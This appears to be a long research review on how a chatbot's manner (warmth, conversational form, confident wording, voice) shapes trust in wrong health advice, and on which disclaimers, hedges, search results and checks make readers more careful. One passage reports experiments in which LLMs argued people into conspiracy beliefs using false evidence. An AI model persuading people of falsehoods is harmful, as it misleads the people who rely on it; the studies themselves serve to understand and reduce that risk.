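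Despite the paper's subtitle, the experiment can't show that AI has special authority, because everyone knew the verdicts came from an AI assistant and no group received the same verdicts from a doctor or a stranger. People may move towards almost any suggestion when they are unsure, as the physicians in *Do as AI say* seem to have done.

People's stated trust in the assistant also only weakly predicted how far their beliefs moved. When explanations were plausible, the correlation between the two was no stronger than 0.36 for any statement. Landrum, Sun and Shekar all relied on ratings and did not measure whether readers' beliefs changed. An AI label that lowers trust by 0.2 points may therefore do little to stop a wrong answer from persuading someone.

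## Does a warm, confident or humanlike manner make wrong answers more believable?

An AI label may lower trust slightly, but people may think less about the label once a chatbot has greeted them and sympathized about their headache. Developers have a reason to make chatbots pleasant, since people who vote on Arena favour a positive tone. Researchers often call all such features humanlike, but readers have different reasons to respond to each one:

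| Feature | In an answer about painkillers | What a reader could sensibly infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "I'm so sorry you're in pain!" | Nothing about the dose |
| Confidence | "You can take both" instead of "You can probably take both" | Something, if the wording reflects the real chance of error |
| Conversational form | Greetings, text that appears as if typed, memory of an ulcer mentioned earlier | Memory may make the advice fit better, but greetings and typing don't |
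| Embodiment | A voice or an animated face gives the answer | Nothing about the dose |

In experiments, people trusted false health advice more when it was presented as a conversation. A warm manner made people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, though it may have had a similar effect on correct ones. There is less evidence that confident wording matters. When an LLM used facts to argue people out of false beliefs, a humanlike tone made no significant difference.

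### A health assistant that gave false advice

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*), Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant called Aida. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the participants were US adults aged 18 to 77 and all saw the same prepared dialogue.

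One version of the chatbot Aida greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The other version did none of this. Both gave false health claims, which stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University).

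People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that a conversational manner can make false advice more credible. However, the conversational version combined several features, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Removing the typing effect from a health chatbot wouldn't harm patients, but removing its memory could, because it might then recommend ibuprofen to someone who had already mentioned an ulcer.

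Aida also never gave a correct answer for comparison, so conversation may raise trust in good advice just as much.

### Less like a machine, but no more accurate

Liao and Sundar explain the result by the negative side of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational version weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted Aida more. According to Век, conversation did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective. The proposed path is therefore:

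conversational manner → weaker belief that machines are cold and rigid → more trust

On this account, conversation makes people less doubtful of a machine's answers without giving them any more reason to believe those answers. For example, someone might doubt that a machine can judge whether a pain is worrying, then lose that doubt when it asks how they slept.

The reason for the increase in trust is less certain than the increase itself. Random assignment shows that the conversational manner changed people's responses, but not that it increased trust by changing their beliefs about machines. People might have come to trust Aida for some other reason and then described it as less mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the increase to *social presence*, the feeling of being with another person. Both explanations could be right,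 since people who feel they are with another person are unlikely to describe Aida as cold.

A conversational format could make a machine seem less like a machine and therefore less objective, which should lower trust. With this possibility in mind, researchers in Germany gave 1,059 people information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either as static text or as a chat that unfolded step by step, and attributed it to either a scientist or an AI chatbot. The main result they reported in May 2026 concerned the source rather than the format. People found the scientist more trustworthy than the chatbot and the scientist's information more credible.

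### What happened when people checked Aida's claims

Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned people to four ways of checking Aida's claims. One group had no way to check. Another saw only a cue, a third had to click on a button that checked the claim before they could go on, and a fourth could click on it or skip it. (McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a button that didn't work.)

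The cue alone did not lower trust. People who clicked the button found the information less credible, and their trust in Aida also fell. In the group that had a choice, 61 of 122 people clicked.

The group that had to check provides better evidence because people were randomly assigned to it. The 61 volunteers may already have been suspicious, like the people who hovered over citations in Ding's experiment. If checking lowers credibility equally for everyone, an optional button that half of people use would achieve half of the possible reduction. It would achieve less if the people who skip it are the ones who most need it.

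Because every claim was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would also restore confidence in advice that turned out to be right.

### Static text, chat and voice

Earlier work by Christine Anderl and colleagues did vary accuracy. In two preregistered experiments published in 2024, participants judged the credibility of accurate or partly inaccurate information presented as a static encyclopedia entry, as a text conversation with an AI agent, or through a voice assistant. The wording was the same in all three, but people were better at detecting the inaccuracies in the static text. This was true whether or not the tools were labelled Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa, so Wikipedia's reputation can't explain the difference.

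This is more worrying than the result with Aida, because it suggests that conversation makes people less sensitive to accuracy (a negative b₃ in the earlier equation) as well as more trusting. One possible reason is that listeners can't go back to a doubtful sentence as easily as readers of static text can. But the problem also occurred with the text agent, so it doesn't require speech.

Speech may still have an effect of its own. In another 2024 experiment, Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 US adults use a simulated LLM. People who both read and heard its answers rated the information as more accurate than people who only read them. Neither team tested an animated face, which might make a chatbot seem more like a doctor or make people uneasy.

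### A warm chatbot, with the web a click away

In ordinary use, people can look up a chatbot's answer elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, allowed for this when they tested warmth. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. (Dolphins was right and Asian elephants wrong.)

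The chatbot was neutral in half of the study's conditions and warm in the other half. The warm chatbot gave the same facts as the neutral one but reworded the answers. It began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

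The published coefficients convert into these odds ratios, where 1 means that warmth made no difference:

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 | 0.057 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.347 |

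Doubling the odds is a substantial effect. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 57% chance with the warm one. The intervals are wide, though, so the true effect could be small.

Warmth increased agreement with incorrect answers, as Yazan and colleagues stress, but the estimated increase for correct answers is almost the same and only just misses statistical significance. Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was correct or incorrect, as the persuasive format did in the 100-answer example.

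People agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers but did not clearly do worse on those questions. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth could therefore lower a person's score only on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

The analysis could distort these estimates because it adjusts for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, both measured after they had seen the answers. If warmth works partly by raising trust, adjusting for trust removes part of its effect. The raw rates of agreement with each chatbot would be easier to interpret.

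The difference in warmth between the chatbots was also modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

A warm manner had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had taken the wrong answer options from common but misleading search results. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they chose for themselves whether to do so, so the tools may not explain the difference.

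None of the questions were about health. People might be more skeptical of a cheerful answer about chest pain than of one about elephants, or they might find it reassuring and check it less. In a finance experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, which Yazan's team cites, people trusted an extroverted LLM adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

Warmth may make wrong answers more common as well as easier to accept. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five LLMs to write more warmly and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Yazan and colleagues excluded this effect from their experiment by setting the facts before adding warmth. Users of a real chatbot could face both effects.

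### Tentative answers that still sounded confident

*But it sounded confident* is a survey in which 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Some answers were worded confidently and others tentatively. The researchers judged ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate, but didn't ask a clinician to verify them.

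People rated each answer from 1 to 7. Averaging the published scores within each type of answer gives:

| Type of answer | Number of answers | "The chatbot sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

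The wording barely affected how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded, while accuracy changed their ratings by more than a point. Participants may have rated how convincing the advice was rather than how confidently it was expressed. If so, hedging would do little to warn readers who find the advice plausible. This would fit the finding that readers found LLM fact-checks more persuasive than professionals' fact-checks, even though the LLM versions expressed less certainty.

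Another possible explanation is that the tentative answers weren't very tentative. One included "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which has a single hedge and is otherwise quite reassuring. The researchers didn't check beforehand that readers could tell the two tones apart. But some participants evidently noticed the hedges. According to an LLM's summary of their written comments, words like "probably" and "maybe" had reduced their confidence in the advice.

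People were also about a point more willing to follow inaccurate advice when the wording was tentative, but the answers differed in content as well as tone. One of the confident answers told a person to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous", which many readers would know to be wrong. The answer about eye strain was more plausible, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate, the highest share for any of the inaccurate answers. The survey included only two or three answers of each kind, and everyone read them in the same order, so it can't separate the effect of tone from that of content.

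For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about the effect of disclaimers. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% for those without one. The wording of the disclaimers also varied.

The participants spotted errors better than readers in many other studies. They trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice, whereas Shekar's participants barely distinguished GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones. The errors in this survey were probably easier to see. A confident or friendly manner is unlikely to mislead someone who already knows that chest pain can be an emergency.

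### A humanlike tone that made no difference

The best evidence against a large effect of manner comes from a preregistered experiment with 955 people, which Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello and colleagues published in 2025. Each participant described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and an LLM argued against it with facts and evidence. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the LLM as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it wrote in a humanlike conversational tone.

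The conversations reduced people's confidence in their false beliefs, and neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the LLM's compelling messages persuaded people, regardless of who seemed to be delivering them.

Accurate facts can't be the whole explanation, because LLMs can also argue people into false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which LLMs argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The LLMs changed average belief substantially in both directions. Participants who were given arguments for the conspiracy rated the LLM as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who were told the truth.

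But when the researchers instructed the LLM to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Its replies were still fluent and responsive, so most of its persuasive power must have come from the false or misleading evidence it was earlier allowed to use. Costello and colleagues didn't vary warmth or tone, but their result suggests that these add little to an argument with no supporting evidence.

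### Why the results might differ

The Aida experiment and the 955-person study seem to conflict, but they differ in at least four ways that could explain their results:

- Aida made false claims that stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. The LLM in the other study gave people facts and evidence about a belief they had described themselves. Manner may matter most when readers have little else to judge by, as dual-process theories predict.
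- Aida was always wrong, while the other LLM was arguing against false beliefs. A humanlike manner might help errors to pass unnoticed but add nothing to a sound argument.
- Liao and Sundar measured trust and credibility. Boissin and colleagues measured how far people changed their minds. Someone can like and trust a chatbot more without being any more persuaded by it.
- Liao and Sundar compared a conversation with a stripped-down exchange. In the other study everyone had a conversation, and only its tone varied, so the conversational form could have affected both groups equally.

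The last difference seems the most important, because it also accounts for the results from Anderl, who again compared conversation with something less conversational. If so, people would be responding to the back-and-forth of a chat more than to its tone. Yazan's result for the warm chatbot doesn't fit this neatly, since all the participants had a chatbot and only its tone varied. But the estimate of that effect was imprecise, and the chatbot gave short answers to questions on which most people had no prior opinion, so tone could influence them more.

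Conversation can also help people resist health misinformation. In a test described in the University of Oulu's *Research*, 65 people tried either Forty, a chatbot that teaches this resistance, or more traditional methods such as reading educational material and writing essays. The chatbot increased their resistance more. The reasons are unclear, but whatever makes a conversation good for teaching could also help it spread errors.

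A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would give people right and wrong health answers, vary warmth and conversational form separately, and support half of the answers with evidence. If manner matters mainly when readers have little else to judge an answer by, its effect should shrink when they see evidence. If it mainly makes errors harder to notice, it should raise acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. The researchers would need to record people's decisions as well as their ratings.

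## Which warnings and checks make readers more careful?

A company could add a warning or give readers a way to check answers, in case a friendly chat makes bad advice sound right. These measures range from a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which readers can easily ignore, to designs that make people search the web or commit to their own answer first. Showing search results next to an answer has some of the best supporting evidence. Several of the measures that work also make people like the product less.

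### How often do health answers include a disclaimer?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to LLMs released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four, two of which (GPT-4.5 and Grok 3) gave no disclaimers. Over the whole period, disclaimers were rarest on questions about medication safety and drug interactions, appearing in 2.5% of answers.

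These figures depend on a strict definition. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer can't replace professional advice, so "ask your doctor" didn't count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patients' messages to four LLMs in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers said the person should consult a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but 89% of its answers in the second study told people explicitly or urgently to see a professional. The questions also differed, because Reis and colleagues chose only messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms who were asking for advice.

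Disclaimer rates vary just as widely in other audits. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to written questions about back pain, but flagship models included none when the question came with an image. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, 60% to 97% of answers about children's hip X-rays had disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues report that 1.05% of answers about medical images had one in 2025, although their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash (26% to 69%, depending on the type of image) imply an average nearer 10%. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined a disclaimer and which questions it asked.

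Placement also matters, because a warning can only work if readers see it. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews initially showed no disclaimer to people who searched for medical advice (reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). They had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end to find a note, in small, light type, with advice to consult a professional and the warning that "AI responses may include mistakes".

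Google did not deny this. A spokesperson said that the Overviews often recommend seeking medical attention "when appropriate" in the text itself, which is the part people read. Pat Pataranutaporn, who worked on the study in which laypeople rated GPT-3's answers as highly as doctors', told the newspaper that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust".

Some searchers may not know that they are reading AI text. In October 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the AI Overviews label had disappeared from some desktop results, though it remained on phones.

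### Do standing warnings work?

A disclaimer on every answer can't show readers which answers are wrong. A disclaimer on only some answers could help if LLMs added it where they were more likely to be wrong, but they don't seem to do this reliably. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, researchers described ten fictional eye emergencies to the models. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear relationship between how often its answers to a case had a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Reis and colleagues found that all four LLMs they tested gave stronger advice to see a doctor when the case was more urgent. This is useful to patients, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong, because an answer about an urgent problem may be correct.

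A standing warning might still make people read more carefully. The evidence is mixed:

- Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, cite a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limits did not change trust.
- Bo, Wan and Anderson tried a permanent disclaimer in their experiment with logic problems and bean-counting. Their interventions reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people judge when to rely on the advice.
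- Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, describe an earlier experiment of their own in which a warning helped people to detect fabrications. It did so without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers.

The last result may be more favourable because participants had been asked to rate accuracy, so they were already looking for errors when they saw the warning. Someone worried about a rash is trying to find out what it is, and may have seen the same warning many times. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* calls for long-term studies of how people's reactions to warnings change, which a single session can't show.

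### Cards that explain the risks

Zhou and colleagues tested a much fuller warning with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards that each named a risk, explained it briefly and showed a health conversation where it arose. In one, someone asks how to prepare for having a baby with their partner, and the chatbot replies as if the partner is a husband. The cards covered the risks of LLMs either in general or in health. Two of these four groups also read about how LLMs work, including why it is hard to trace the source of what they write.

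Everyone then saw the same five conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in AI assistants for health information. Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. The explanations of how LLMs work may have lowered it slightly further, but not significantly (p = 0.071).

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not significant. The written comments suggest why. Many people concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Others doubted that the cards applied to them. One wrote that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used".

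Zhou and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the five answers, so their study can't show whether the cards helped people match their trust to each answer's accuracy. The questionnaire also included questions about AI assistants in general, such as whether people would give an assistant their address.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the cards as a way to correct miscalibrated trust. They argue that the people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most, and that the cards brought these people's trust closer to that of people who knew more. This is persuasive only if the better-informed people trusted LLMs about the right amount, which they didn't test. The evidence that the cards affected the two groups' trust differently is also weak (p = 0.033, in one of at least ten such tests).

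The confidence result is also ambiguous. A warning could improve people's judgement and still lower their confidence score, because those who were wrongly sure they knew when to rely on a chatbot should have become less confident.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A warning inside the answer is harder to miss. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer unaided, and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong, and all were lightly edited from answers Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023.

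One of these groups saw no expressions of doubt. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the third, half of the answers began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
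|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

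Kim and colleagues then looked at right and wrong answers separately, in an exploratory analysis. With yes-or-no questions, anyone who gives the wrong answer when the AI is wrong has agreed with it, so the published accuracy rates convert into acceptance rates:

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
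| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

People in the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made them warier of the system in general, without making them reject more of its correct answers.

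The hedges were placed at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They improved judgement probably because people could look things up. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Random hedges would probably help much less if readers had nowhere to check.

The experiment favoured hedging because the AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points and of wrong answers by 8.4. On those figures, hedging an answer at random leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the thresholds rise to about 97% and 93%. These rough numbers suggest that a very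 accurate chatbot should express doubt selectively.

Hedges need to appear where an answer is likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the hedges LLMs produce on their own match their errors poorly, and later training tends to reward confidence. There is still little follow-up work on this. In the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, expressions of doubt made people more likely to open a source, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues. A better test would place hedges mostly on wrong answers to health questions, then measure how many right answers people reject.

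### Can a chatbot's style get people to open sources?

People check sources less often than they say they do. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link for roughly a third of the AI's answers, but for about two-thirds they reported basing their decision on their own reading of the linked sources. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links as reading the sources.

Degachi and colleagues tried to encourage checking by changing the chatbot's personality. In their experiment, 57 people read a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health, in which one of the chatbot's three replies contained an error. Each reply linked to two pages with accurate information. A "scientific" version of the chatbot used statistics and technical language, while a "friendly" one used emojis and jokes. The researchers expected people to find the scientific version more authoritative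 and therefore check it less.

Most people (38 of 57) opened no links with either version. The friendly version did not significantly increase the number of different links people opened, but it was associated with more visits to the source pages (p = 0.007). On this basis, Degachi and colleagues call persona design a promising direction.

The result is too uncertain to justify much optimism. Four people visited source pages more than 20 times each and together made at least 40% of all visits. The researchers used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. Here the variance was about 16 times the mean, so the p-value is much too small unless the other variables in the model explained most of that variation. The chatbot's personality also had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with it, how accurate they were or how much they trusted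 it.

A friendlier tone probably won't get people to visit other pages if they use chatbots to avoid doing so. One participant said that they use a chatbot "to get information in one place" and would go to Google if they wanted other pages. Another was satisfied partly because the answer had links, but hadn't checked them.

### Search results beside the answer

Nahar and colleagues showed 560 US adults nine answers to general questions, some about health, without requiring them to open anything. Three answers were genuine, three had subtle errors and three had glaring ones. One genuine answer was that swallowed gum generally passes through the digestive system. The subtly wrong version added that gum can often block the intestines, and the absurd version was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

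One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a web search before rating each answer.

| Rated accuracy (1 to 5) | Answer only | Results shown | Search required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaring errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| **Genuine minus subtle errors** | **0.32** | **0.62** | **0.74** |

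Search results lowered the ratings of wrong answers but not of genuine ones, and the interaction was significant. The gap in ratings between genuine and subtly wrong answers roughly doubled. Readers became more sensitive to accuracy (a positive b₃ in the earlier equation), an improvement that most of the other measures have not shown.

Making people search did not protect them from errors any better than showing them the results, but it did raise their ratings of genuine answers. The results were about equally relevant and correct in the two groups. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system provides evidence for its own claims.

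The benefit is limited, because even with search results, people rated subtly wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers measured ratings, not decisions, and about 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer. Searching can backfire when the results are poor. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate misinformation became more likely to believe it. Poor results may also explain why opening web pages did not help people in Yazan's experiment. A patient who checks a chatbot's answer on Google may end up comparing it with another AI answer, the AI Overview at the top of the page.

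### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In the painkiller example, a chatbot might ask, "Which of these two drugs do you think is riskier for someone with an ulcer?" and answer only after the reader has chosen. Readers who had picked ibuprofen would notice if the table listed acetaminophen as the riskier drug.

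In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The first showed the suggestion only after people had made their own choice, the second made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

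Asking people for their own answer first may not work well for health questions. Most people know something about food, so their first guess about a meal contains some information. Someone who has no idea whether a drug interacts with a blood thinner can only guess, and comparing that guess with the chatbot's answer won't help them spot an error. Kim and colleagues decided against asking for a first answer because they didn't expect their participants to know any of the answers. Answering first could also do harm if people become attached to their answer and reject a correct one from the chatbot.

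Readers may still misjudge an AI's advice even if they commit to their own answer before seeing it. Everyone in an experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone before seeing GPT-4o's advice, and they still had trouble telling good advice from bad.

In a version for patients, a chatbot could ask about things they do know before answering, such as whether they have an ulcer or kidney disease and which medicines they have taken that day. This might improve the answer and make patients think, but it wouldn't help them spot a mistake in the medical facts.

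### Three tests

A good warning or check should make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. If it is optional, people also have to use it.

| Measure | Lowers acceptance of wrong answers? | Spares right answers? | Do people use it when it is optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Mixed results | Yes, in one experiment | Easy to ignore |
| Cards explaining risks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
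| First-person hedges | Yes | Mostly | A web search for about a third of hedged answers |
| Friendly persona | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | A third of people opened a source |
| Search results shown | Yes, in ratings | Yes | No action needed |
| Search required | Yes, in ratings | Yes, and rated them higher | Not tested |
| Cognitive forcing | Yes | Less clear | Not tested, but people disliked it |

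Uncertainty colours would get mixed marks, since they helped in the test about cars but not on medical questions.

Readers often skip optional checks. In the Aida experiment, only half of the people who could skip the fact-check button used it, even though it was in plain view.

Search results shown beside the answer work best overall because readers don't have to decide to check. The experiment used general questions for which reliable pages were easy to find, so the next trial should use health questions and real decisions. A Google page with an AI Overview is similar, but the ordinary results are below the summary, where many readers may never see them.

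Companies have little commercial reason to adopt the measures that work. People who saw or ran searches rated the LLM about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 among those who saw only its answers, although the answers were the same. First-person hedges and cognitive forcing had similar drawbacks.

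## Does presentation change what people do, and who is most affected?

A warning or check that readers dislike would still be worthwhile if it led them to better decisions about their health. But nobody seems to have followed real patients to see whether a different layout, tone or set of citations changed what they did about an illness. The closest evidence is a large randomized study in which people decided what care an imaginary patient needed, and those with a chatbot chose no better than those without one. The study didn't vary presentation, but it shows where presentation might matter. In surveys, many people say they follow a chatbot's advice and few say they check it. There is much less evidence on which readers are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

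### Why most studies stop at ratings

Most researchers invent medical cases and ask people what they would do, because it is harder to study what people actually do. Researchers can collect a trust rating seconds after someone reads an answer, but to record what that person does, they have to find someone with a real problem, wait, and learn which tablets they took or whether they saw a doctor. Testing whether people are sensitive to accuracy would also require giving sick people wrong answers on purpose, which ethics committees are unlikely to allow. Shekar's participants said they would follow GPT-3's low-accuracy answers almost as readily as its more accurate ones, but they were only imagining that they were the patient.

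*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that experiments on whether people follow chatbots' advice mostly measured what people intended to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* has the same limitation, though it covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offered a structured questionnaire or a chat with an LLM. The site recorded what care users said they would seek, not what they did. Because users chose their own format, a difference between the two groups could come from the people rather than the format.

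Trust is also a poor predictor of whether people use AI for health information. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, about a third of people who had recently used AI for this purpose trusted its accuracy, a third distrusted it, and a third did neither. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, found that 69% of those who used AI for physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount". Gallup's neutral option may explain much of the gap between the polls, which is another reason to be cautious about any single trust figure.

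### Chatbots did better alone than with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study led from the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

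Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three LLMs.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
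| LLM named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| LLM alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The controls had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots, which implies that a little under half of the controls named one. They were also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors most want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

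Choosing the right level of care matters more for a patient's safety than naming the disease. The chatbots neither helped nor hurt people's choice of care level, and better communication could have improved it only by a limited amount, because the LLMs themselves were right just 56.3% of the time on average. Copying the LLM's choice would have raised people's accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, compared with about 60 for naming conditions.

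The study can't establish whether the layout of the health service's pages led to the controls' better results. Those pages also differ from a chat in content, and the controls may have used more of their own knowledge.

### Where the information was lost

Participants did not always give the LLM all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with a message containing only part of it. Missing details came up later in seven of those 16. Across the whole study, the LLM named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in only about 69% in conversation with participants.

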